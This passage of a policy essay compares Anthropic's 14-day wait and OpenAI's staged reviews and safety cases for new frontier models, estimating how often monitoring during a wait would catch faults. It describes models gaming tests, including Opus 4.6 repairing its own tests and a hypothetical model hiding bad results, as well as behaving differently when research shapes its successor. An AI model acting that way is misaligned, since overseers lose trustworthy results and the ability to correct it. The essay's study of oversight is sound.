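These estimates are very uncertain. They are also generous, at least for the longer wait, because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A rule limited to "significantly greater" capabilities would encourage companies to avoid the wait by releasing many modest upgrades.

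Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this estimate is probably slightly too low. A six-week delay to one training run can matter less than repeated two-week waits because the rest of the research continues during the delay.

The larger disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very low would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, a wait of 14 or even 90 days is mainly useful as practice.

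### What people could learn in two weeks

The delay is also meant to give people time to find problems, and there is some evidence that they would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. OpenAI tested it before letting a limited number of staff use it, but their use exposed new kinds of failure that the tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it learned to build new tests.

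This suggests that people should give a model ordinary work during a waiting period and watch it closely, since they learn more that way than by leaving it idle. Anthropic's wait applies to capabilities research, so staff could presumably use a new model for other work during the 14 days.

A rough calculation shows what the extra days are worth. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000, and that staff run 1,000 sessions a day. The chance of at least one such case in *n* sessions is

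1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

That is about 10% after one day, 75% after 14 days and 99.8% after 60, so two weeks is a big improvement on the 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview. But these figures assume that monitoring catches every case. If it catches only half, the chance of finding one within 14 days falls to about 50%.

Some faults would probably go undetected even if the waiting period were much longer. If a model repaired a testing program in a way that hid bad results, the results would look good on both day 14 and day 90. A model might also behave well in routine office work but differently in research that could influence its successor, and a waiting period that excludes such research can't reveal the difference.

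Thorough outside scrutiny also takes longer than two weeks. METR spent 11 weeks (77 days) assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day or 60-day one. METR was studying the company's progress as a whole, so an evaluation of a single model might be quicker. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could begin before the waiting period starts, which would make a short wait more useful.

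### A review instead of a fixed wait

OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. Once staff can use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, the company adds protection against large-scale misuse.

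OpenAI's review delays a step in the chain that Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't cover, since that wait applies only to capabilities research. Anthropic's wait ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has found, unless the company extends it, while OpenAI's review ends when the company is satisfied, which could take hours or months.

Anthropic's engineers were short of time when they let Opus 4.6 repair its own tests, and a review under the same pressure could become a formality. A guaranteed minimum of a fortnight would protect reviewers from that pressure, and requiring a review would put the time to use. Amodei's proposals for legislation include both a fixed minimum period and a review. They would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to use a new frontier model internally.

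The quality of a review depends on the evidence it requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

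Lifland doubts that pacing should rest on safety cases at present, because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped that disputes over whether a model is safe enough seem unavoidable. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which requires less judgement, although somebody would have to verify it. Mowshowitz is harsher and calls the standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "still woefully inadequate".

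Both companies' measures are also tied to new models, but a company can improve an agent without a new model by having the agent rewrite its own harness, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. During a 14-day wait, Anthropic's staff could have the previous Claude rewrite their research tools in the same way, and the rule would not slow this down.
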